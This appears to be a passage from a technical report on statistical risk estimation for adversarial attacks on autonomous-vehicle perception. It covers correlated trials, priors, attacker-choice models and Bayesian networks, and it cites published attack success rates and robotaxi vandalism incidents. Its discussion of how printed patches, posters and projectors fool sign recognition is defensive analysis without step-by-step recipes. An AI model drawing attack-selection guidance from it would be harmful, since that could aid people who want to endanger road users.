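The 30 combinations in the commercial tests share four cars, two types of sign and twelve printed attack patterns. If one car's software resists one pattern, it will probably resist similar ones, so each further failed attack on that car provides less information than a failed attack on a new car would.

The effective sample size expresses this loss. Each trial has a variance of s × (1 − s). Suppose the n trials fall into groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between trials in the same group and none between groups. Within a group, each trial varies together with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the group's total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The variance of the overall average is then s × (1 − s) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n. An average of independent trials would have the same variance if their number were:

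effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 30 combinations were spread over four cars, an average of 7.5 per car. If ρ, the correlation between results on the same car, is 0.5, the effective sample size is 30 / (1 + 6.5 × 0.5), or about 7 trials. This report's calculation uses the measured group sizes but an illustrative value of ρ. The effective sample size would be 30 if ρ were 0, and 4, the number of cars, if ρ were 1. The groups were unequal because one car recognises both types of sign and accounts for 12 combinations. Allowing for this lowers the figure for ρ = 0.5 to 6.4.

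As a rough correction, an analyst can scale the counts down to 0.47 successes in 7 trials. The uniform prior then gives a mean of 16%, with an interval from 1% to 45%, and the sceptical prior gives a mean of 1.4% (own calculation). The correction increases the ratio between the two means from four to twelve. The uniform estimate rises from 9.4% to 16%, although no new attack has succeeded, because the prior mean of 50% has more weight when there are fewer trials.

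A standard estimate from the results puts ρ at about 0.2 if the groups are the five sign-recognition functions and close to zero if they are the four cars (own calculation from measured results). Both estimates depend on just two successes, which is too few to rule out 0.5. The evidence is clearer that repeated drives are not independent. If all 90 drives had been independent, each with a 6.7% chance of success, there would have been only a 0.2% chance of all three drives agreeing in every combination, as they did. Treating the data as 6 successes in 90 would therefore make the uniform prior's interval, 3% to 14%, narrower than the evidence justifies.

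Video frames raise the same issue on a larger scale. The miss rates in the 2023 simulations came from at least 400 frames each, but frames from one video are correlated. With ρ = 0.5, 400 frames from one video give about as much information as two independent frames (own calculation; illustrative ρ). *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) handles this better by sampling 8 to 12 frames per drive-by, half a second apart, and using a statistical method that allows for correlation within each drive-by.

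The formula also helps in planning tests. With four cars and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed eight, however many patterns the researchers try, and the 30 combinations already provide seven. Testing one combination on each of 30 unrelated cars would provide up to 30, so adding a car increases the effective sample size much more than adding a pattern.

### Sharing information between cars

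An analyst could pool all the results, which assumes that every car is equally vulnerable, or estimate each car separately from a handful of trials. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives each car its own attack success rate but assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, which the model estimates at the same time. The fewer trials a car has, the more its estimate is pulled toward the overall average.

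Bowyer and colleagues use a model of this kind for AI test questions that come in clusters. Each group's rate comes from Beta(cμ, c(1 − μ)), where μ is the overall rate and a larger c means that the groups are more similar. The correlation within a group is 1 / (c + 1), so ρ = 0.5 corresponds to c = 1. In their simulations of clustered data, this was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a general framework for such models for AI tests with nested data.

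For the commercial cars, the natural groups are the five sign-recognition functions, and both successes were against the same function. The table shows how the estimates depend on c, with μ set to 9.4%. The estimates are this report's own calculations from measured counts and illustrative values of μ and c.

| c | Correlation within a group | Estimate for the function with 2 in 6 | Estimate for each function with 0 in 6 |
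|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 24% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 15% | 7.2% |

A complete analysis would put priors on μ and c. We can learn little from five groups about how much cars differ, so the prior for c would largely determine how much a success on one car raises the estimate for another. The hierarchical model therefore still depends on assumptions, but they are now about how similar different manufacturers' software is, which people can discuss.

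The success rate may vary even for a single car. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software updates and changing surroundings can violate the usual assumption of independent trials with a fixed probability, though they still consider it a useful approximation. The approximation is weaker for attacks than for ordinary failures, because a single update may close a particular weakness or open a new one.

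### Attacks that nearly always work or never do

With c = 1 and μ = 9.4%, the attack success rate for a new sign-recognition function has a 64% probability of being below 1% and a 7% probability of being above 50% under the model (own calculation). Most of the probability lies near the two ends of the range. An analyst can express this more directly as a mixture of two kinds of combination, those where the attack nearly always works and those where it never or hardly ever does.

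The commercial results suggest that success rates differ widely between combinations, since attacks in each combination succeeded on every drive or on none. If attacks succeeded 95% of the time in a fifteenth of combinations and 1% of the time in the rest, the observed pattern would be about 760,000 times as probable as under a single rate of 6.7% for all 90 drives (own calculation from measured results, with illustrative values for the mixture). This ratio exaggerates the evidence, because the mixture's values suit results already known, but a single rate clearly fits badly.

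The models give almost the same average, but they lead an analyst to expect very different results after one attempt. Suppose 9.4% of combinations are vulnerable, with the same 95% and 1% success rates as before.

| Expected success rate on the next attempt against the same car | Uniform prior, single rate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt on that car | 9.4% | 9.8% |
| After one success | 12% | 86% |
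| After one failure | 9.1% | 1.5% |

We calculated these figures ourselves from the measured count and the illustrative mixture values. Under the mixture, an attacker who succeeds once against a car model has probably found a method that works reliably against that model.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) offers a physical reason for such sharp contrasts. Yuan and Zhang reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions, placed a fixed adversarial patch in them and varied the camera's position. They call the set of distances, angles and other conditions in which a patch succeeds its "operational envelope". In component-level tests on 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, patches that worked from the view used to design them often failed outside a narrow envelope. An attack will therefore keep working or keep failing depending on whether the car's approach lies wholly inside the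 envelope or outside it.

Two groups are too few for some results, however, such as the violation rates of 10%, 40% and 80% among the redesigned attacks in the 2023 simulations. Adding a third, broad group to the mixture would cover such cases.

*Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1961. It reserves some probability for the case that something always happens and the same amount for the case that it never does. This is different from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that carries his name. With a quarter reserved for each case and the rest spread evenly, 30 failures in 30 runs raise the probability that the attack never works to 94%. The mean for s is then 0.2%, compared with 3.1% under the uniform prior, which rules out an exact zero (own calculation; measured count, illustrative weights). The hypothesis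 that an attack never works may be reasonable for one pattern against one version of a car's software, but hardly for all future attacks.

### Published success rates as a prior

Published rates are the obvious source for an informative prior, and 51.6% looks like a firm starting point. But it is the average of just three papers, with rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%. To turn a mean μ and a variance into a Beta prior, as *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) suggests for pilot trials and expert opinion, an analyst sets:

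a + b = μ × (1 − μ) / variance − 1

The variance of the three rates is 0.128, so a + b is 0.95. The rates differ so much that the prior should count for only about one trial, not 10 or 30. After 2 successes in 30 trials, this prior gives a mean of 8.1%, the same as the Jeffreys prior (own calculation from measured rates). The estimates of 18% and 29% in the earlier table come from treating the published average as much more certain than the variation between the papers' rates justifies.

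The average is probably also too high. Papers about failed attacks are hard to publish, so unsuccessful patterns rarely enter the literature. Wang and colleagues then chose these three methods because the methods had already transferred to other models in physical tests. Two earlier studies had tested attacks on a commercial car, but each used a single car model and tried each attack once. The FTE attack succeeded in one of those studies but did not succeed on any of the four cars tested later.

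Many published figures come from white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the target model. These results can be quite reproducible. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the three attacks and obtained white-box rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. The rates are credible for the conditions tested, but an attack on an unknown car would face different conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a physical success rate of close to 80% when the attacker knows the model, and weaker transfer to other models. The signs were A4 prints, much smaller than real traffic signs. Yuan and Zhang report that tests that paste a warped patch into an image can also overestimate success, predicting high rates at close, oblique angles where the physical patch almost never works.

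When the target models are older, it is less clear whether the estimate is too high or too low. A newer detector may resist patterns that defeated YOLO v2, but attacks improve as well. Ma and colleagues reached a 97% success rate on two production cars with posters that create false signs. They drove past each setup ten times and cleared the car's sign memory between drives. If each car counts as one trial, the result is two vulnerable cars out of two. A uniform prior then gives a mean of 75% for the share of cars vulnerable to such posters, with an interval from 29% to 99% (own calculation).

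A better prior would start from a quantity closer to what the test measured, such as the 12.6% average success rate for transfer attacks that hide signs, corrected for sign memory. A prior centred there gives a posterior mean of 8.2% if weighted as 10 trials and 9.6% if weighted as 30 (own calculation from measured rates, with illustrative weights). The weight makes little difference because this prior agrees with the data. That agreement is only partly independent evidence, since Wang and colleagues devised the correction for sign memory after seeing how rarely the attacks worked on real cars. Zhao and colleagues consider finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles an open problem that depends on the case. An analyst can also look for the worst estimate among all priors consistent with the beliefs they can defend.

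### Driving situations with almost no data

An average success rate can also hide differences between driving situations, such as a clear day and a foggy night. Estimating the rate separately for each situation reveals these differences, but leaves some situations with hardly any data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) examined this problem in *CUBICS* for ordinary perception failures, without attackers. Their method divides the conditions a car may encounter into situations and keeps a separate Beta-type estimate for each. They tested it by estimating how well the detection model YOLOv12 finds people in a large set of driving images.

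The model detected 65% of the people both across all conditions and on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The researchers then varied the prior mean from a pessimistic 10% to an optimistic 90%, always giving the prior the weight of two imagined trials.

| Situation | Observations | Estimate with prior mean 10% | With 50% | With 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, people | 4,242 | 64.99% | 65.01% | 65.03% |
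| Fog at dawn or dusk, people | 22 | 22% | 25% | 28% |
| Foggy night, trucks | 1 | 7% | 33% | 60% |

We calculated the estimates of 7% and 60% with the same formula; the rest come from *CUBICS*. The prior has practically no effect on the clear-day estimate, moves the fog estimate by almost 7 percentage points, and largely determines the estimate for trucks on a foggy night. The test images for that last situation contained only one truck, which the model missed, so the raw detection rate would be zero, while the neutral prior gives 33%. Herd and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the estimate comes with a high uncertainty, which shows that the situation needs more testing. That is reasonable as long as users see the uncertainty, but anyone who sees only the 33% might mistake it for a measurement.

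The weight of the prior matters as much as its mean. If the prior counted as ten imagined trials instead of two, the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk would range from 19% to 44% (own calculation from measured counts and an illustrative weight).

Wrong labels can distort an estimate even more. Herd and colleagues found that a few clear-day observations wrongly recorded as fog visibly raise the fog estimate. If 1% of the clear-day observations were mislabelled this way, the estimate would rise from 25% to 51% (own calculation from the measured counts, with an illustrative error rate). An analyst who fills a gap in attack data with results from a different car or sign takes the same risk.

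The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Three conditions with two values each already make eight situations, and a realistic list of conditions would leave many situations with little data. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which can use data from similar situations to improve the estimates for sparse ones. They also state that their method doesn't cover conditions nobody anticipated, including adversarial ones. The method weights each situation by how often it occurs in normal driving, but an attacker can choose the situation, such as a foggy night.

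## How often attacks are attempted

Researchers can estimate the success probability s on a test track, but the attempt rate λ depends on how many people want to attack a car, and why. To estimate λ, an analyst can use expert scores of how attractive each attack is, counts of past incidents, or a model of the attacker's decision. Only the counts directly give a rate in attempts per million miles. The scores give the relative attractiveness of attacks, and a decision model gives the probability that someone who considers an attack will carry it out.

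### Scoring attacks by their appeal

An attack that works well in a paper may still be one that nobody wants to use. Lasers can disturb a car's sensors with a high success rate, but the equipment can cost around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) therefore scores how likely people are to use each kind of attack in real life.

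A review of 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 sorted the attacks into eight types and rated each type for ease of deployment, stealth and cost. The rating that suits an attacker best counts as 1, a medium one as 2/3 and the worst one as 1/3. Each type's score is the product of its three ratings.

| Attack type | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a picture of a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
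| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage sticker covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light, laser or infrared light, sound (each) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The order is plausible, since anyone with a printer can make a printed image and passers-by may take it for an advertisement. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that they chose the values subjectively and that finding the real ones would require a user study.

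The larger problem is the multiplication. Chakraborty and Chen write the score as a probability, P(A | R1, …, Rn), where A means that an attacker uses the attack and R1 to Rn are its ratings. They calculate it as P(A | R1) × … × P(A | Rn), on the grounds that each rating influences the attacker independently. Bayes' rule leads to a different formula. If the ratings are independent given the attack, then:

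P(A | R1, …, Rn) ∝ P(A) × P(R1 | A) × … × P(Rn | A)

Each factor P(Ri | A) equals P(A | Ri) × P(Ri) / P(A). Substituting this puts n copies of P(A) in the denominator and leaves one in the numerator:

P(A | R1, …, Rn) ∝ P(A)^(1−n) × P(A | R1) × … × P(A | Rn)

The score leaves out the term P(A)^(1−n), so it doesn't include the base rate P(A), which is the probability, before considering an attack's ratings, that attackers use it.

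Suppose the base rate is 10%, and each of three favourable ratings would on its own raise the probability that the attack is used to 20%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is far below the base rate even though each rating raises the probability. Bayes' rule gives relative weights of 0.2³ / 0.1² = 0.8 for use and 0.8³ / 0.9² = 0.63 for non-use, so the probability of use is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.63), or 56% (own calculation with illustrative inputs, assuming that the ratings are also independent when nobody uses the attack).

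Adding more ratings makes the distortion worse. Chakraborty and Chen plan to add four more characteristics, including the attacker's knowledge and the success rate. An attack type rated medium on all four would lose 80% of its score, even though attackers would be no less likely to use it (own calculation). The scores therefore can't be read as probabilities, and a score of 1 doesn't mean an attack is certain.

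The scores can still be used to rank attacks. Printed images and patches take the top two places whatever values the three rating levels have, as long as the best rating counts as 1 and the others are lower in order. Third place depends on the exact values. If a medium rating counted as 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage stickers would drop to 0.25 and fall behind specially shaped objects. The gaps between scores are less reliable than the ranking. No score can be lower than 1/27, so a printed image can never appear more than 27 times as likely as a laser, even if the true ratio is in the thousands.

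### Feasibility ratings

The car industry has its own threat analysis procedure, set out in the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Analysts rate how severe an attack's consequences would be and how feasible the attack is, then combine the two ratings into a risk level. In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues applied the standard to 35 papers on attacks against cameras. They based feasibility on the knowledge, equipment and expertise an attacker needs and on the distance from which the attack works.

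Kühr and colleagues rank the attacks in nearly the reverse order of Chakraborty and Chen. They gave two projector attacks the highest risk level, five, and a sticker attack a two. These levels also reflect impact, but the researchers attribute the sticker's low rating to low feasibility. Much of the difference between the rankings comes from the choice of criteria. Only Chakraborty and Chen scored stealth, which counts against projectors, and only Kühr and colleagues scored the attacker's knowledge, which counts against stickers designed for one particular model. A transfer attack doesn't require that knowledge, but transfer attacks rarely worked on commercial cars. A sticker can therefore be hard to make and effective, or easy to make and mostly useless, so an analyst has to choose λ and s for the same version of the attack.

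Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, also followed ISO/SAE 21434 but rated the feasibility of attacks using stickers and specially crafted objects as medium, because the attacker has to get close. They considered it easier to insert manipulated images into a model's training data. They describe the ratings as their own subjective judgement, made without incident data or a panel of experts.

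A rating of "medium" also has no unit, so it could describe an attack that people try once in a million miles or once in a billion. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) criticizes risk matrices, the tables that combine ratings of likelihood and severity, for giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The same limitation applies to *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024), which reviewed more than 170 papers and rated exposure and severity qualitatively. It calls for more realistic security evaluations, which would improve estimates of s more than estimates of λ.

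*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates most of the assessment for machine-learning systems in general. A system's owner fills in a questionnaire about what an attacker could see and change. For each attack, the software multiplies the relevant answers to get a feasibility score. It then multiplies that score by a success rate from published papers and an impact score, and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 10. Three experts rated the accuracy of the rankings at an average of 9 out of 10 across six systems, none of which was a vehicle. The experts saw the rankings before judging whether they looked right, and did not assess whether anyone had tried the attacks.

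FRAME's scores are unsuitable as estimates of λ for two reasons. FRAME rescales feasibility so that the most feasible attack on a system always gets 1 and the least feasible 0, so the scores would hardly change if every attack became ten times harder. The scores also already include success and impact, so an analyst who used them for λ and then multiplied by s and h would count both twice.

### What people have done to robotaxis

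Most publicly reported attacks on driverless cars are crude. In 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded a Waymo car, vandalised it and set it on fire. In January 2025, people surrounded an empty Waymo car at a red light in Los Angeles, tore off a door and smashed its windows (*Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say*, Los Angeles Times). Nobody was hurt, and Waymo called such events rare. In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo car at a Los Angeles junction and pulled parts out of its roof while shouting at the sensor on top (*Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic*, International Business Times).

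Incidents in Denver in autumn 2026 come closer to an attack on the driving system. A man stopped in front of Waymo cars, surrounded them with traffic cones so they could not move, and threw eggs at them. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that police and the company link him to at least 30 egg attacks since the service began there in September. Cuthbertson, in *Waymo hit with costly cleanups after driver traps 30 robotaxis*, explains that "coning" works because the software treats cones as hazards it must not cross.

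Whether cones should count toward λ is debatable. A strict definition of a perception attack excludes them, since the perception system detects the cone correctly and the planning software follows a sensible rule in stopping the car. A broader definition includes any object that someone places to mislead the car about the road. The strict definition gives zero perception attacks in Denver and the broad one perhaps 30, although the man responsible may not have used cones every time.

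Even under the broad definition, the Denver count is hard to turn into a rate, because one person accounts for all of it. If the fleet of just over 100 cars drove a million miles during those weeks, and the prior for the number of attempts per million miles is Gamma(1, 10), treating the 30 incidents as independent gives a posterior mean of 2.8, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.9. It is more realistic to count one attacker and assume that each attacker makes 30 attempts. Applying the same prior to the number of attackers per million miles then gives a mean of 5.5 attempts per million miles, with an interval from 0.7 to 15 (own calculation; reported number of incidents, illustrative mileage and prior). The mean about doubles, but the uncertainty is far greater, because the rate now depends on whether another such attacker appears.

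The number of recorded incidents also depends on who reports them. Waymo authorised its investigators to report seven of the Denver incidents to the police, so a count of those reports would have missed more than three quarters of the incidents. The eggings were easy to notice because the cars needed cleaning, but an operator may never find out about a sticker on a road sign if the car reads the sign correctly.

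### What a record without crashes implies

None of these reports describes an injury crash caused by a perception attack. The true number could still be above zero, because news coverage isn't a systematic search of crash records and an investigator might not recognise an adversarial pattern at the scene. Even if the number were confirmed to be zero, the estimate would still depend heavily on the prior.

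This calculation assumes that no such crash occurred in the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo reported through June 2026. The rate of these crashes is the risk figure R, so the data can be used to estimate R directly, without estimating the four factors separately. With a Gamma(a, b) prior, the posterior mean is a / (b + 271.3) crashes per million miles, or about a / 270 if b is small. The table uses priors with b close to zero and shows crashes per billion miles (own calculation from measured mileage and an assumed count of zero).

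| Prior shape a | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.1 |

The posterior mean is proportional to a, the number of imagined crashes in the prior. More miles without a crash would lower all three estimates, but their ratios would stay the same.

If b is large, the data hardly change the estimate. A prior of Gamma(1, 1000) has a mean of 0.001 crashes per million miles, the illustrative value of R. After 271.3 million miles without a crash, the mean falls only to 0.0008. Even if the true rate were 0.001, there would be a 76% chance of seeing no crash over that distance (own calculation).

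These figures put an upper limit on the rate of crashes but not on the rate of attempts. With the illustrative values for the other factors, one attempt in a hundred leads to an injury crash. The upper bound of 11 crashes per billion miles would then allow 1.1 attempts per million miles, or about 300 attempts over the whole distance without an injury. If s were 0.02 instead of 0.2, it would allow 3,000 (own calculation). The lack of crashes is therefore consistent with either very few attacks or many attacks that fail.

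The bound is weaker still if investigators sometimes fail to recognise that an attack caused a crash. If they would identify only one in ten such crashes, 271 million miles with none identified provide only as much evidence as 27 million miles would with perfect detection, and every value in the table rises tenfold. That detection rate needs its own prior, and there are no data on it either.

### Predicting the attacker's choice

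The simplest prediction assumes that attackers will keep choosing attacks as they have in the past. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard way to calculate it. The analyst gives each type of attack a small number of imagined past uses, adds the real ones, and divides each type's sum by the total for all types.

Chakraborty and Chen's scores could serve as the imagined uses. They add up to 2.63, which would give projected light a 1.4% share of all attacks. If an operator then recorded five attacks, all with projected light, its share would rise to 66% (own calculation from the published scores and an illustrative count). The scores would provide an estimate while there are no records and quickly lose influence once there are some. They describe only the mix of attacks, so the total number has to come from another source.

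Past choices are also a poor guide to how attackers will respond to a new defence. Conventional risk analysis, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out, can't model the strategic thinking of an intelligent adversary. Adversarial risk analysis addresses this by working through the attacker's decision from the defender's point of view:

1. The analyst lists the defender's options and the attacker's options, including doing nothing.
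2. For each combination, the analyst works out what the attacker could expect to gain, given the attacker's aims, costs and beliefs about success.
3. Since nobody outside knows these exactly, the analyst puts a prior on each, draws a value from every prior and finds the attacker's best option. After thousands of repetitions, the share of draws in which an option comes out best is the probability that the attacker chooses it.
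4. The analyst uses these probabilities to calculate the expected cost of each defence and picks the cheapest.

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A defender decides whether to spend 100 on protecting a computer system. An attacker sees this decision, then decides whether to spend 100 on an attack. The attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if the system is unprotected and 0.2 if it is protected. A successful attack is worth 200 to the attacker and costs the defender 200.

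Without protection, the attacker expects to gain 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 and attacks. Protection lowers the expected gain to 0.2 × 200 − 100 = −60, so the attacker doesn't attack. The defender therefore buys protection, because its certain cost of 100 is less than the expected loss of 0.8 × 200 = 160 without it.

In this example, the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants. Suppose instead that the attacker's gain from success is uncertain. Without protection, the attacker will act if the gain exceeds 125, because 0.8 × 125 just covers the cost of 100. With protection, the gain must exceed 500. The last two rows of the table use exponential priors, which make small gains most likely but allow very large ones. The rest of the example is unchanged (own calculation; Wang and Neil's inputs, illustrative priors).

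| Prior for the attacker's gain | Attack probability, unprotected | Attack probability, protected | Defender's expected cost, unprotected | Defender's expected cost, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 200 | 100% | 0% | 160 | 100 |
| Exponential, mean 200 | 54% | 8% | 86 | 103 |
| Exponential, mean 400 | 73% | 29% | 117 | 111 |

If the attacker's gain is given a prior with the same mean instead of a fixed value, protection is no longer worth its price, because many potential attackers would gain too little to attack. Doubling the mean makes protection worthwhile again. Both the attack probability and the best defence therefore depend on the prior about the attacker's aims.

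These probabilities apply to someone who is already considering an attack, so an analyst has to multiply them by the number of such people per million miles to get λ. With 0.2 such people per million miles, the second row would give 0.11 attempts per million miles without protection and 0.016 with it (own calculation; illustrative inputs). An estimate of this number has to come from outside the decision model, possibly from surveys or incident reports.

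### A competitor who always attacks

Rios Insua and colleagues worked through a fuller case, in which a company with 60 employees faces a competitor who may flood its website with traffic. The competitor can launch between 0 and 30 attacks. They assigned probability distributions to the competitor's chance of getting caught, the cost of getting caught, the effect on the market and the competitor's appetite for risk, and simulated 1,000 decisions for each level of protection.

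| Protection, in gigabits per second | Probability of at least one attack | Average number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.8 |
| 2 | 100% | 27.8 |
| 5 | 100% | 26.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

We calculated the averages from the published probabilities. Moderate protection hardly reduces the number of attacks, while the strongest option deters the attacker completely, so a constant percentage reduction in λ would describe the attacker's response badly.

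The 100% comes from assuming that the competitor cares only about money. The model includes uncertainty about how much risk the competitor will accept, but not about this motive. An attack costs €792, the chance of detection is about 0.2%, and the potential gain is large, so the simulated competitor always attacks. Most real companies presumably would not commit a crime against a rival even on these terms. If nine in ten competitors would never consider it, the probability of an attack on the unprotected company would fall from 100% to 10% (own calculation; illustrative share).

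Banks and colleagues divide an analyst's uncertainty into three parts, each of which needs its own assumptions. The first is about the outcome once both sides have acted, which for a car depends mostly on s and h. The second is about the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources. The third is about how the attacker makes decisions, which could be by calculation or on impulse. An analyst can combine several kinds of attacker in one model, each with its own probability. The man in Denver might fit a model of someone who enjoys stopping robotaxis, but that model would be of little use for predicting what a person who wants to cause a crash would do.

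### Switching to another method

Attackers can also respond to a defence by choosing another method. Rios Insua and colleagues state that blocked attackers usually give up and move on to another target or another kind of disruption. They give no data for this, and the attacker in their model has only one method. FRAME doesn't model switching either. When Shapira and colleagues added a defence to a system that rates product reviews, FRAME's scores for the two attacks the defence counters fell by 70%, while its scores for all other attacks stayed the same. An attacker who can no longer use the first two would probably look more closely at the others.

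In a simple example, an attacker can either put up a printed poster, which costs 10 and succeeds 20% of the time, or use a projector, which costs 30 and succeeds 30% of the time. The prior for the attacker's gain from success is exponential with a mean of 100. A new defence reduces the poster's success rate to 5% but does not affect the projector's.

Without the defence, the poster is the best option if the gain is between 50 and 200, and the projector is the best option above 200. With the defence, the poster is never the best option, and the projector is worthwhile above 100. The table shows this report's own calculation of what 100 potential attackers would do. All inputs are illustrative.

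| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 39 | 63 |
| Use a poster | 47 | 0 |
| Use a projector | 14 | 37 |
| Successful attacks | 13.5 | 11.0 |

The defence stops three quarters of the poster attacks that would otherwise succeed, and it deters many attackers altogether. But successful attacks fall by only 18%, because projector attacks nearly triple. If everyone had kept to their original choice, successful attacks would have fallen by 52%.

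The size of this effect depends on the prior for the attacker's gain. The next table repeats the calculation with two other means.

| Mean gain | Fall in successes if attackers keep their original choice | Fall if they respond to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 46% |
| 100 | 52% | 18% |
| 300 | 23% | 3% |

A defence against posters works fairly well if most attackers are pranksters who won't make much effort, but it achieves almost nothing against people determined enough to pay for a projector. An analyst who knows nothing about attackers' aims could justify any row of the table.

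The risk estimate can account for attackers switching methods if each method has its own λ, s, d and h, and R is the sum over all methods. The attempt rates must then be updated together whenever a defence changes. A single λ measured before the defence was introduced would not capture the switch, and neither would testing the defence against posters alone. Attackers may also redesign the poster to get around the defence, which would lower d.

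Attackers who don't know about a defence won't give up or switch because of it, and road users can't see a software update. In the example, a secret defence would at first reduce successful attacks by 52%, compared with 18% for a defence that everyone knows about. This advantage would shrink as attackers noticed that their posters no longer worked.

### The case for game theory

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that most research on attacks against machine learning uses game theory to predict the opponent's behaviour. It centres on the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. A good argument for this approach is that it derives the attacker's behaviour from the payoffs, whereas an analyst who is free to choose a prior for the attacker's aims can produce almost any attempt rate,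 as the examples above show. A defence chosen this way already allows for the attacker's best response, so it should hold up against a capable attacker who reasons carefully. This matters if attackers read the same research papers as manufacturers.

The main reply is that analysts have to make assumptions about the payoffs too. Standard game theory assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other side knows them, but attackers have good reason to hide what they want. Banks and colleagues add that real people often don't behave as the theory predicts, that some games have several equilibria and no clear way to choose between them, and that solutions can be sensitive to errors in the assumed payoffs. They also find game theory too pessimistic, because it tends to assume that the opponent will do the most damage possible. In the poster example, an attacker who cared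 only about success would use the projector with or without the defence, so the defence would appear worthless. Banks and colleagues concede that none of their objections is decisive.

Game theorists can drop the assumption of known payoffs by supposing that the attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own aims, and putting a prior on the types. Banks and colleagues show that when the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defence, this leads to the same decision as adversarial risk analysis. The prior on types plays the same role as the prior on the attacker's aims in adversarial risk analysis, so both methods need a prior.

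The approaches can differ when the attacker can't see the defence. The attacker then has to guess what the manufacturer has done, and the analyst has to estimate that guess, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the manufacturer expects. Studies cited by Banks and colleagues suggest that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead, except in highly structured games such as chess. The analyst can stop adding steps when there is no more information and use a non-informative prior for the remaining step. For a hidden defence in a car, that would be a prior on what attackers believe about the car's software.

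## From a perception error to a crash

No news reports describe an injury crash caused by a perception attack, so analysts can't estimate the harm probability h by counting crashes. Instead, they model the steps between a perception error and a crash, using networks of conditional probabilities, models in which a car moves between safe and dangerous states, or simulated drives.

### Bayesian networks

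A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow runs from a parent node to a child node whose probabilities depend on it, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has only a prior. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete course of events:

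P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In this example, an attack may hide the stop sign at a junction. The parents of the node "injury crash" are whether the self-driving car runs the sign and whether another vehicle is crossing. All values in the table are illustrative.

| Car runs the sign | Another vehicle is crossing | Probability of an injury crash |
|---|---|---|
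| Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | 0.01 |
| No | Yes or no | 0.00001 |

If another vehicle is crossing 10% of the time, h is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 3.9%. An attacker who picks a junction where another vehicle is crossing 80% of the time raises h to 24%, although the car and the attack are the same. The network can also be used to infer the cause of a crash. If cars run the sign in one approach out of 1,000 at the quieter junction, an investigator who knows only that an injury crash happened there can infer an 80% probability that the car ran the sign (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

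### Scores used as probabilities

A Bayesian network's arithmetic is exact, so its results are as good as the probabilities in its tables. Behfarnia and Eslami (2019), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs*, built a network for GPS spoofing, in which an attacker sends a car fake satellite signals. The network has 16 two-state nodes and covers six techniques for recognising a fake signal. They suggest that analysts could treat cameras and lidar the same way.

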